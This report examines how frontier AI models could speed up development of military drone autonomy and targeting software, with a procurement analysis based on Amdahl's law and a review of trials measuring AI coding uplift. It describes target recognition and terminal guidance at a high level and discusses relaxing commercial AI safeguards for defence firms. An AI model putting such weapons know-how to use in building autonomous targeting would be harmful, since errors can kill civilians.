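# Frontier AI in the Development of Military Drone Autonomy and Targeting

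## How drone autonomy and targeting software is made

A military drone is an aircraft that flies without a crew on board. Drone autonomy is the share of flying, navigating and finding targets that software does in place of a remote pilot. That share is still small. Russia and Ukraine build millions of uncrewed vehicles a year, most of them first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a soldier steers through a live video feed. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by a former US Army aviation officer, reports that most of these vehicles are only as effective as their pilots. The video feed usually travels by radio, which both sides jam. Militaries are interested in autonomy because a drone that can navigate and finish its flight without a link to its pilot is much harder to stop.

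People in this field use the word "autonomous" loosely. A US Defense Department directive defines an "autonomous weapon system" as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Ukraine has no legal definition, and people there often apply the word to any uncrewed vehicle with a few automatic functions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. As of March 2025, the study had found no full autonomy at the front, only separate functions that each took over part of the pilot's job.

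A drone's autonomy is mostly software. General-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, can help develop it because they write and correct software, although they were not designed to fly aircraft. The most capable of these models at any given time are known as frontier models.

### The autonomy stack

Engineers call the layers of software that let a drone perceive, locate itself, plan and steer its autonomy stack.

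| Layer | What it takes in | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and tracking | Frames from a daylight or thermal camera, sometimes radar or sound | The place of each object in the frame, a category, a confidence score, and a track from one frame to the next |
| Position-finding without GPS | Camera frames, motion-sensor readings, stored maps or satellite images | An estimate of position, orientation and speed |
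| Mission planning | A goal, a map, known threats, the aircraft's range | A route, usually a list of waypoints |
| Flight control | The desired movement and the current estimate of position and speed | Commands to the motors and control surfaces |
| Terminal guidance | A chosen target and its place in each new frame | Steering corrections until the drone arrives |

*The Unified Autonomy Stack* (Dharmadhikari, Khedekar et al., 2026) shows how the layers fit together in a civilian, open-source system for flying and walking robots, built at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Its perception module combines readings from cameras, radar, a laser scanner and motion sensors to build a map and estimate the robot's position on it. A planning module computes a path across the map, and a navigation module turns the path into low-level commands for an ordinary autopilot such as PX4, which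 is also free software. Because maps contain errors, the team added a learned collision-avoidance policy that works directly from depth readings, and beneath that a last-resort safety filter. They flew the system in an underground mine, a forest and a ship's cargo hold. Anyone can download the code, so a good part of what a drone needs to fly itself is already public.

Some designers merge the layers. *FLYINGTRUST* (2025), a benchmark for small-drone navigation, groups systems by which blocks a neural network has replaced: perception alone, perception with planning, control, or several blocks at once. Learned perception can handle poor images better and respond faster. But merging blocks leaves engineers fewer intermediate results to inspect when the aircraft behaves unexpectedly.

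Finding position without GPS is difficult. One method, visual odometry, estimates a drone's movement from how features on the ground shift between camera frames. Small errors add up, so long-range drones also compare the camera image with satellite and terrain data loaded before take-off. As Steckler noted, this works best for aircraft flying high, because their view of the ground resembles satellite images. A drone flying at treetop height has no equivalent reference. CSIS reported that the American manufacturer Skydio raised the maximum altitude for its visual navigation from 30 metres to 300 with better geometric methods and a large stock of its own flight data.

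Automatic target recognition is the military name for software that detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data. The software scans for anything of interest, assigns each object it finds to a category (a truck, a person, a building), then tracks the object and predicts where it may go next. In Ukraine, the working range of such systems had grown from about 300 metres to an average of one kilometre by early 2025.

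Terminal guidance is narrower. After the link to the pilot fails, it keeps the drone on a target that someone has already chosen. When the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated its system to CSIS, the pilot put a moving truck in the zoomed part of the picture and flipped a switch. One algorithm then tracked the truck while another flew the drone. Such software doesn't need to recognize the target as a truck, because it only has to follow a patch of the image. CSIS put the share of drones reaching their targets at 70 to 80 percent with this help and 10 to 20 percent without it, though the hits were not very precise.

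The Ukrainian defence ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes both this arrangement and a more ambitious one, in which a drone enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts on its mission instructions. The two can look alike on video, but the second depends far more on the detector, because no person has confirmed that the object is labelled correctly.

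All of these functions predate modern AI. Steckler pointed out that American weapons have used automatic target recognition, terminal guidance and backup navigation for decades. The difference in Ukraine was the price and number of drones that carry them.

### The development cycle

Flight control is a mature field with good free software. Detection software needs continual rework, because a new camera, season or type of camouflage can degrade a detector that worked last month. Developers therefore work in a loop, and AI models help with some steps but hardly at all with others.

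**Gathering and labelling images.** A detector learns from pictures in which people have boxed and named each object. Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million such frames from the battlefield. They come mostly from DELTA, the armed forces' system for sharing live information about the front, and were captured by thousands of cameras and infrared sensors, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). In the early years, volunteers and private teams did much of the labelling, following written standards for resolution, season and metadata. The Avengers team also kept a separate set of images for testing, with tanks in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes or beneath anti-drone nets, so that a model could not score well just by memorising its training pictures.

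The ministry considers it virtually impossible for a private company to build a dataset of this size and quality, so it restricts access. Ukrainian developers must pass a security check to use a related platform, according to *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine). Up to 12 British firms may train models on the Avengers data, but only inside Ukraine's system, according to *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026). The United States has plenty of sensors but much less usable data. In 2024 the manager of a US Army AI project described the Army's data as scattered and unlabelled.

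AI models can do much of the labelling itself. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, had several general-purpose models propose boxes around vehicles in aerial pictures and asked people only to accept or reject each one. Earlier studies they cite found that checking a box this way takes about one second, compared with 26 seconds to draw one by hand. Reviewers can remove wrong boxes this way, but a vehicle that every model misses stays unlabelled.

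In *Foundation-Assisted Active Learning for Object Detection Annotation*, a project with ties to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Zhang, Zumbrun and colleagues (2026) used general vision models to help choose which images people should label. Their method compares the outlines from those models with the predictions of the partly trained detector and sends the images with the most doubtful results to human annotators. It helped most at the start, when few images had been labelled. The general models sometimes split one object into several fragments, which made an uninteresting image look varied, so the team had to add a correction. No labelling tool can supply real footage of a vehicle that has never been filmed.

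**Training a detector.** Developers usually start from an existing open model, train it further on their labelled images, test it on images held back from training, and repeat with changes. This stage suits AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves by running programs and correcting their own work, better than any other in the cycle, because the work all stays on a computer and every attempt produces a score. Ukrainian teams also keep each training job small by using several specialised models, each for footage from a particular kind of drone or satellite, which they found more accurate than one large model for everything.

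Synthetic images can help developers find the scenes where a detector performs poorly, so that they can collect real images to improve it. Panev and colleagues used Imagen 3, Google's image generator, to make 5,453 artificial aerial scenes covering 304 combinations of setting, season and weather. They tested three types of detector on these scenes, each trained on three real datasets, and found that the detectors were often weak in cities and industrial areas, as they were with real pictures. The team then collected around 2,000 real photographs of one weak type of scene and added them to training sets of roughly 28,000 to 147,000 images. Accuracy rose by up to 13 percent on a standard measure that counts a detection as correct when the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least half of their combined area. The study used cars and trucks photographed from directly overhead, which are easier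 to detect than a tank under a net.

Engineers must shrink an object detector to fit the small chip on a small drone, often one of Nvidia's Jetson line. They remove parts of the network, store its numbers less precisely, or train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). This reduces accuracy. Steckler puts the accuracy of the best detectors on such chips roughly 30 percent below that of their laboratory versions. An AI agent can produce and test many compressed versions overnight, but software cannot remove the limits set by battery weight and heat.

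Ukrainian companies sell autonomy as a module about the size of a bar of soap, with a chip, software and sometimes a camera. One maker, ZIR System, told CSIS that integration takes from several weeks to a month because every new drone needs manual adjustment. An AI assistant can write the code that connects the module to the autopilot and search flight logs for the cause of a fault, but people still have to place the camera, balance the airframe and fly the drone.

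Learned software also makes the job harder. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop on civilian drones, explains that the usual methods of assembling systems assume that components behave predictably. A neural network may stay within a limit throughout its training and then exceed it in a new situation.

**Testing.** AI models can build simulated landscapes, write test cases and sort through the results. But according to Butler and colleagues, methods for coordinating a fleet that work in simulation may deadlock or swing back and forth with real aircraft, and a model that keeps updating never quite matches the version that the testers approved. Fixes can also backfire. When developers of self-driving cars trained them on crash data, the cars began to swerve so sharply that they crashed more often. US law requires field tests of weapons under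 realistic combat conditions, and those take place on a range, where weather, crews and aircraft limit the pace of testing.

**Updating after the enemy adapts.** Both armies in Ukraine put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery, and they hide real equipment under smoke and heat-masking covers. Developers respond by retraining their models on recent footage, then shrinking, fitting and testing them again. Zvook, a related Ukrainian system that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, illustrates how long data collection can take. CSIS found that when a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings and then upgrades all its listening stations remotely. Faster programming would do little to shorten the time needed to collect recordings.

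### Three military uses of general-purpose models

Reports about "AI in drone warfare" often run together three things that have little to do with each other technically.

A general-purpose model can help engineers develop a system by writing code, labelling images or running experiments. When used this way, the model stays in an office or data centre, and the drone carries only the resulting software. Later chapters cover how much difference this makes.

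A general-purpose model can also run on the drone or on a nearby computer that directs it, which is called edge deployment. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the AI policy institute GovAI, finds that large models will be too slow for many fast tasks and too big for small aircraft for at least another one to three years, and that small models cannot handle many complex decisions. Reliability is another obstacle. *The Gap Is in the Geometry* (2026), a review of research on aerial video, concludes that accuracy depends heavily on altitude, viewing angle and object size, and that a model's skill at answering questions about a scene does not carry over to acting in it. According to a Royal Australian Air Force briefing note, the Pentagon is backing specialised models because of general-purpose models' shortcomings on the battlefield.

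The third use is helping staff officers choose targets. The best-known example is Maven, a US targeting system that now includes Claude. Maven handles intelligence and workflow at a headquarters and produces a list for people to act on.

Evidence about one of these uses is a poor guide to the others. Claude helped speed up American targeting, but that does not show it can help anyone build a better seeker. Similarly, a language model that fails to steer a quadcopter may still write excellent code for the software that steers it.

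### Degrees of access

States and companies differ in which models they can use and on what terms. Open-weight models are the least restricted, because anyone can download their trained parameters. A military developer can run one on an offline computer, retrain it on secret footage and put a smaller version on a drone, and the original maker cannot take it back. The best of these models are Chinese, according to GovAI, so the US military may have to choose between a rival's model and a weaker American one.

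Closed models stay on the AI company's servers. Customers reach them only through the company's own interface, according to CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, and the company can filter requests or close an account. An ordinary commercial account therefore gives a drone maker strong programming help, subject to the AI company's conditions. GovAI reports that safeguards hamper developers who want code for military autonomy, and that these developers cannot retrain the leading closed models on military data. It is less clear how much the safeguards restrict this work, since much of an autonomy stack is the same as in civilian robotics. *Mind the Gap* (2024) had already warned that no method reliably keeps commercial models from contributing to surveillance and targeting.

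A classified deployment puts a closed model on a protected government network, where engineers can use it with secret images and test results, though the contract may still rule out certain work. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without the limits that Anthropic had demanded. Developers can also relax safeguards for chosen customers without using a classified network. GovAI recommends that they consider giving vetted defence firms access to frontier coding tools with fewer restrictions.

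A developer can also use a new model before its public release and share it early with a government. Privileged access means any use of a frontier model that others lack, whether through secrecy, a contract, relaxed safeguards or early release. Rivals may erode this advantage by distilling a strong model, which means training a weaker one on its answers, a risk that GovAI raises. They may also steal the model's weights, which is one reason companies may hesitate to let their models run in a combat zone.

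### Speed and lead

One question is how much sooner a team with a frontier model can get working software onto aircraft in regular military use. The fair comparison is with a team that has the next-best model, since almost nobody now has to work without one. Even if the frontier model makes writing code much faster, it could shorten the whole development cycle only slightly if most of the time goes into collecting footage, adjusting airframes and flying tests.

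The other question is whether frontier models can give a state a lasting military lead. Even if the best models do speed the work, a state with privileged access to them gains a lasting advantage only if its rivals cannot soon do the same with open-weight models, distilled copies or last year's commercial models, and only if its own forces can adopt the improvements as fast as engineers produce them. A lead may also depend on data, since Ukraine's scarcest asset may be its combat footage. The Jetson chips that process such images on board have been found in both Russian and Ukrainian drones.

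## How much faster coding can shorten a weapons programme

An AI assistant can speed up programming, but people also have to test, approve, buy, build and learn to use a drone. How much the whole schedule shrinks depends mostly on how long those other stages take.

### Amdahl's law

The same arithmetic applied to computer design in the 1960s. Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM, had colleagues who expected the next big gains to come from linking many processors together. Amdahl (1967) replied that about 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs went on managing data and seemed to have to run one after another. He thought that designers might halve this overhead in special cases but were very unlikely to cut it to a third. Because extra processors would not reduce the overhead, he concluded that computers could reach at most five to seven times the one-at-a-time rate, however many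 processors worked on the rest.

His paper contains no equations, but the formula that now carries his name takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a project takes time T, and a new tool speeds up a share p of it by a factor s. The rest of the project, (1 − p)T, takes as long as before. The affected part used to take pT and now takes pT/s. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speed-up of the whole project, S:

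S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). If coding takes a tenth of a schedule, a tool that writes all the code instantly makes the project only 1.11 times as fast.

The numbers in this example are invented. A team needs twelve weeks to write the software for a new drone, and an AI assistant makes that work four times as fast, so it takes three. If testing and approval take another 78 weeks, the whole schedule falls from 90 weeks to 81. The share of the original schedule spent writing software, p, is 12/90, or about 0.13, and the project runs 1.11 times as fast. If testing and approval take two weeks, the total falls from 14 weeks to five. In that case p is 12/14, or about 0.86, and the same assistant makes the project 2.8 times as fast.

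The assistant saves nine weeks in both cases, but the saving matters more in the second, where cutting each version from 14 weeks to five lets a team finish ten versions a year instead of fewer than four. The approval rules have a larger effect than the assistant. Without AI, cutting approval from 78 weeks to two would shorten the project from 90 weeks to 14, making it 6.4 times as fast. The fourfold speed-up of coding is an assumption, and the next chapter covers what experiments have measured.

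The formula is accurate only if the stages follow one another and speeding up one leaves the others unchanged. Neither condition fully holds in a drone programme. A factory can build airframes while programmers finish the software, so faster programming may save no time. Software written in a hurry may also need more testing.

### Approval times in Ukraine

The two approval times in the example roughly match a real change. CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, a January 2025 study, found that before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, a new weapon took one to two years on average to enter Ukrainian service. It had to pass factory tests and state trials before a military commission, and be registered under NATO's stock number system. After the reforms, drones and electronic warfare equipment often received approval in two weeks.

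But these two figures describe different procedures. The old one covered weapons of every kind and ended in full adoption. Under the new one, a system needs only operational approval, formerly the last step, which permits limited use in combat. That approval is valid only in wartime, and officials expect to put every system through the full procedure once the fighting stops. Ukraine gained much of its speed by skipping steps and letting front-line units find the faults. Contributors to War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, write that soldiers in Ukraine evaluate new technology as soon as it reaches the battlefield.

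The government has since removed more steps, most recently in a reform dated 2 March 2026, according to World Law Group's *Ukraine Simplifies the Codification of Military Products* (2026). A company no longer has to wait for the state to confirm an urgent need before its product can enter the approval process. The maker's own quality certificate is now enough for the military to buy a drone, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's announcement *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*. The ministry (2026) reported that it approved 565 Ukrainian-made drone systems in part of 2026.

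CSIS found that, after approval, signing a contract takes another one to six months and delivery takes three months to a year. Adding these stages to the invented example changes the result considerably.

| Illustrative schedule | Software (weeks) | Approval (weeks) | Contract and delivery (weeks) | Total (weeks) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow approval | 12, then 3 | 78 | not counted | 90, then 81 | 1.11 |
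| Fast approval | 12, then 3 | 2 | not counted | 14, then 5 | 2.8 |
| Fast approval, quickest contract and delivery | 12, then 3 | 2 | 17 | 31, then 22 | 1.41 |
| Fast approval, slowest contract and delivery | 12, then 3 | 2 | 78 | 92, then 83 | 1.11 |

At the slow end, contracts and deliveries take as long as approval does in the first row, and the gain from AI falls back to the level in that row. So even in Ukraine's system, AI coding can speed up fairly little of the work on a wholly new drone. If faster coding makes a large difference anywhere, it will probably be in software updates for drones that units already have, because nobody has to build and ship a new airframe. Government sources told CSIS that private companies were producing entirely new software capabilities within weeks and adding them to existing drones.

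Ukraine also shortened concept and prototype development, the stage that AI assistants are supposed to speed up. This took between three and twenty years before 2022, but only a few weeks to six months by early 2025. CSIS attributed the change to private companies replacing state design bureaus and using commercial technology. Many of the old state projects had served mainly as a means of corruption, so part of the improvement came from ending work that was never going to produce a weapon.

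### Four American programmes

Steckler's dates for several American programmes allow a rough check on the formula. He chose the programmes to illustrate barriers, so they are not a fair sample of what the Pentagon buys.

The MQ-8C Fire Scout is an uncrewed helicopter for surveillance and targeting. In 2011 American forces issued an urgent request for such an aircraft. The Navy gave Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012, and the helicopter first flew a year later. The Navy cleared it for operations in 2019, six years after that flight. If AI had eliminated the year before the first flight, the programme would have taken six years instead of seven, making it only 1.17 times as fast.

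That estimate is probably too low, because engineers went on developing the aircraft during those six years and some of their work must have been software. If software had filled the first year and half of the next six, a fourfold speed-up would have cut seven years to four. We can't tell from the dates which estimate is closer, because they mark milestones and give little information about how people spent the time between them. The long evaluation didn't produce a lasting success either. A series of accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it.

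THAAD, a ground-based missile defence system, took longer still. Its contract dates from 1992, its first tests from 1995 and its first fielding from 2008. After years of failed tests, its manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that the causes were rushed development and poor quality control. Haste in an early stage lengthened a later one and cancelled the time saved, an effect that Amdahl's formula does not include. Software upgrades brought further failed tests as late as 2020. An interceptor that must hit a ballistic missile is much harder to get right than a cheap drone, and a quadcopter should not need thirteen years of trials. But a team runs the same risk on a smaller scale if it uses AI to produce code faster than it can check it.

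Coding hardly mattered in the Replicator Initiative, which the Pentagon launched in 2023 to deliver several thousand uncrewed systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, most of them Switchblades, small attack drones that cost about $100,000 each. The Switchblade already existed, so little was left to develop. Two officials involved told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause of the shortfall. The money came through the individual services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft. One office then managed the purchase of the aircraft and another the purchase of its munition. In a programme like this, p is close to zero, and so is the gain from an AI assistant.

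The Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS) is the counterexample. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and LUCAS was flying in combat in the war with Iran less than a year later. SpektreWorks had reverse-engineered the Shahed, an Iranian attack drone already used in large numbers in Ukraine and the Middle East. Starting from a proven design presumably left less to invent and test. Steckler concludes that the Pentagon should hire more small, specialised firms, and nothing in his account suggests that AI assistants made the difference. Even so, American rules evidently do not require every weapon to take seven years, and p can be much larger for a cheap drone than for a helicopter.

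Figures for money are easier to find than figures for time. Steckler cites a report by RAND, a research institute that does much work for the US military, in which testing and evaluation make up 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. These shares should not be used in Amdahl's formula, which needs shares of time. A crew waiting for a free week on a test range, or for the right weather, uses up time but spends little money. Employing many programmers at once can also make software expensive without making it slow. For Fire Scout, 86 percent of the time between contract and clearance came after the first flight, though that period included development as well as tests.

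In a May 2025 memorandum, the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. The cuts could shorten schedules if the office reviews fewer weapons, or lengthen them if fewer people have to carry out the same reviews. Steckler expects human evaluators to limit the pace of autonomous systems as much as the technology does, which suggests longer waits for review. Two former directors of testing warned of a worse outcome, in which troops get new equipment quickly but it fails when they most need it.

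### Parts, workers and training

Finished software still needs an aircraft to run on. The United States depends on China for drone batteries and rare earth minerals, and American rules restrict Chinese components in weapons. One manufacturer claimed that this makes building a drone in the United States 100 times as expensive. Higher American wages also add to the cost. Kyiv Engineering Corps, a Ukrainian maker of drones and electronics, told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, while a comparable American earns more than $5,000.

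Some parts have only two or three suppliers in the world, and buyers wait a long time for them. Blue Water Autonomy, an American start-up that builds uncrewed ships, said engines are also in short supply because shipbuilders want the same ones that Caterpillar sells for generators at AI data centres. The two industries compete for the same production lines, so the growth of AI is slowing the start-up.

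The Pentagon's buying habits also cause delays. The Army, Navy and Marine Corps have each set up offices to buy drones faster, but Columbia SIPA (2026) found that no one above them coordinates their work. The offices end up with redundant platforms, give companies conflicting guidance, and spend money that never reaches the units that would fly the drones.

Soldiers then need time to learn to use the drones. Operators of the US Army's larger drones train for at least a year before flying real missions. Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that a first-person-view pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. The new American courses on small drones last between two days and three weeks, and it is unclear whether their graduates will be good enough. AI could indirectly speed up fielding if better autonomy reduced the training needed, since a drone that finishes its own approach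 demands less skill. But Ukraine, which uses more of this software than most countries, still trained over 50,000 drone operators in 2025.

Units may also decline to use what they receive. During the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis in Yemen in 2024, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. The code was already finished, so better programming tools would not have got it onto the ship any sooner. The US Army had the same problem for longer with the Shadow, a surveillance drone that it paired with Apache attack helicopters from 2014. The Shadow was slow to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apache handled, so some units left it at home when they deployed. The Army kept the programme going until 2025. Researchers who study how armies adopt technology treat such organisational problems as central.

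An all-out war would remove some of these obstacles. Steckler expects budgets would pass quickly, reviews would shrink and commanders would give up old habits once the consequences became plain. He doesn't expect a war to produce missing batteries or cheap labour. Ukraine has spent years of war trying to do without Chinese drone parts and still cannot.

### Whether AI can shorten the other stages

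The calculation so far includes only the time saved by writing software faster. AI models can also help with testing and paperwork, so the share of the schedule they affect is not fixed. Amdahl's formula can be extended to cover this. If each stage i takes a share pᵢ of the schedule and speeds up by a factor sᵢ, the whole schedule speeds up by a factor of 1/Σ(pᵢ/sᵢ). In the invented example, if AI also halved the 78 weeks of testing and approval, the total would fall from 90 weeks to 42, which is 2.1 times as fast. Halving testing and approval would save 39 weeks, compared with nine from faster coding.

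Delays caused by paperwork do seem reducible. According to CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, Ukraine sped up prototyping and evaluation by replacing paper with digital processes and connecting soldiers directly with drone developers. Ukraine did this with ordinary software, and AI could presumably reduce the delays further. Amdahl acknowledged that engineers had overcome every earlier bottleneck in computing, though in ways that were hard to foresee.

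Recent economic research supports part of the objection. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks performed by machines or people, with one parameter for how much a slow task holds up the rest. At one value of that parameter, the model combines tasks as Amdahl's law does, and an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields put the typical field close to that value. At that value, if machines account for a third of research spending, making them infinitely good at their present tasks would multiply the rate of progress by only 2.25.

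Amdahl's formula with p at one third would give an even lower ceiling, 1.5. The ceiling is higher in Jones's model because the research team can move its budget from tasks that have sped up to those that are still slow. A drone company can do some of this by hiring more test pilots or renting a second range. But if its detector needs pictures of vehicles in snow, it must still wait for winter.

The gains grow when AI takes over more kinds of task. If infinitely capable machines also took over a quarter of the work that people now do, progress in Jones's example would be four times as fast, and if they took over nine tenths, 225 times. No real machine is infinitely capable, so these are upper limits. They suggest that a somewhat unreliable assistant that helps with test planning, data collection and approval could shorten a programme more than an excellent one that only writes code. Jones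 expects enormous gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as software design, and modest ones where experiments take up much of the work. Drone autonomy combines work closer to the first kind, such as training a detector, with experimental work such as flight testing.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, reach a similar conclusion from American economic history. They estimate that if no new tasks had been automated after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, the private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. This implies that most of the growth came from giving machines new tasks. The estimate is uncertain because they used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks became automated each year, a step they call heroic. In their projections, growth speeds up only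 slowly because the tasks still left to people limit overall growth. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects large gains only once machines have taken over the vast majority of these tasks.

Some economists are less cautious. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks, provided automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Models like this cover whole economies over decades, so they cannot predict when a drone will be delivered. But the optimists and the sceptics agree that the outcome depends on how quickly AI can take on the tasks it cannot yet do.

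For drones, some of those tasks look hard to speed up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which deals with AI companies' own research, lists human labour, data and computing power for experiments as inputs that could hold back progress when AI agents do more of the work. A drone developer needs all of these, as well as aircraft, explosives, trained crews and somewhere to fly. The data are also hard to get. An AI agent can write a simulator in an afternoon, but someone has to measure how a new Russian jammer behaves before the simulator can reproduce it. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) consider human judgment indispensable for some research tasks, particularly where data are sparse. Developers facing a new enemy countermeasure usually have little data.

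*Test and Evaluation Trends and Costs for Aircraft and Guided Weapons*, a RAND report by Fox, Boito and colleagues (2004), found that simulation and combined tests had proved their value on a variety of programmes. Yet testing's share of development cost had not changed markedly, because the weapons and their test programmes had become more complex. Something similar could happen with AI, since a team that can write four versions of its software in the time it once needed for one may decide to test all four.

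Some faults also appear only when a fully equipped aircraft is tested in realistic conditions. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American air power think tank, described programmes in which engineers missed such faults because production began after too little testing and with too few aircraft built to the final standard. In the Second World War the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before finishing its tests, and according to Steckler it lost more B-29s to engine problems than to enemy fire.

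Ukraine accepts such risks because its drones are cheap and a person flies nearly all of them. A soldier told Steckler that his unit did not worry about equipment failing at the front, since they would just stop using it. That attitude is harder to maintain when software chooses the target, because a mistake may kill civilians or friendly troops before anyone can stop it. Steckler found that tolerance for unreliable systems falls as they become more autonomous. A navigation update might therefore pass in two weeks while a drone that selects its own targets waits much longer, even if an AI agent wrote the code for each in a few days.

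## Controlled experiments on engineers and researchers using AI

The last chapter's speed-up was an assumption. To measure one, researchers let some people use an AI model while others do the same kind of work without it. Uplift is the difference in how long people take or how much they finish. The best trials randomly assign who gets the model, because people who choose to use AI may be better engineers to begin with, or may save it for work that suits it.

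In these experiments, the effect of using AI ranged from slowing participants by about a fifth to halving the time they took. Almost all the experiments compare work done with AI to work done without it, and few come close to comparing the best model with the next best.

### The 2025 trial that found a slowdown

The best-known trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), found that AI made programmers slower. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks that their own projects needed, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The tasks took two hours each on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude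 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economics experts had forecast a saving of 39 percent, and machine learning experts had forecast 38 percent.

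The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a model is less useful to someone who already knows which file to open. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before. The team examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, found evidence that five of them contributed, and warned that the result might not hold for other kinds of work or for later models.

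That warning still holds, and the 19 percent figure is not a sound estimate for today's models. The gap between perceived and measured speed is harder to dismiss. When a drone company reports that AI has doubled its pace, it is usually reporting perceived speed too.

Earlier trials had found gains, but on tasks the researchers set. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at Google in which 96 engineers did one complex task. It estimates that AI cut the time they took by about 21 percent, with a wide margin of error. Another early trial reported that AI cut the time needed to write a simple web server by 56 percent. Becker and colleagues object that models were probably trained on a lot of code for such servers.

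### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Despite this scale, the size of the effect remains uncertain. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) estimates that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more, so neither group's result rules out no effect.

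METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial missed people and tasks that would have shown it. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, presumably put off others. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

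The first trial also had this problem to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls keeping tasks out of the study if they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended new projects because they were awkward to describe in advance. A drone start-up writing its first navigation module is doing a project of this kind, so METR's figures may understate how much AI would help it.

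METR is considering shorter experiments, higher pay, fixed tasks, and trials that assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. In a May 2026 survey, it also asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers were that AI had multiplied it by between 1.4 and 2. METR (2026) considers surveys a useful complement to other evidence, but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complex numerical questions accurately.

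A large speedup can also add little value, because AI may be helping people with jobs that they would otherwise have skipped. An engineer who builds ten flight simulators in the time that one used to take has gained little if the team needed only one.

Experiments may stop including control groups that work without AI. When the start-up Andon Labs set a standard for Drone-Bench, a test of drone software covered in the next chapter, it let its engineers use coding agents. Anthropic, which worked with Andon Labs, explained that results from people working without AI are less and less representative of how people now make software.

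### Experiments inside companies

Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave a randomly chosen group of developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested completions for a line or block of code. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the results for 4,867 developers and found that those with the tool completed 26 percent more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 points, which puts the plausible range at roughly 6 to 46 percent. Less experienced developers gained more. The companies designed and ran the experiments, according to MIT Sloan, and the academics analysed the data.

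A company's count of finished tasks is a weaker measure than METR's in one respect, because the count also rises if developers split the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this by defining each task before randomizing it.

Most studies of newer tools are not randomised. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's introduction of the AI agents Claude Code and Copilot CLI in early 2026. They compared the output of the first engineers to adopt the agents with a forecast of their output without them, based on colleagues who used neither. The adopters merged 24 percent more pull requests (sets of code changes accepted into a project) than forecast, with an interval from 14.5 to 33.7 percent. The gain did not clearly fade over four months.

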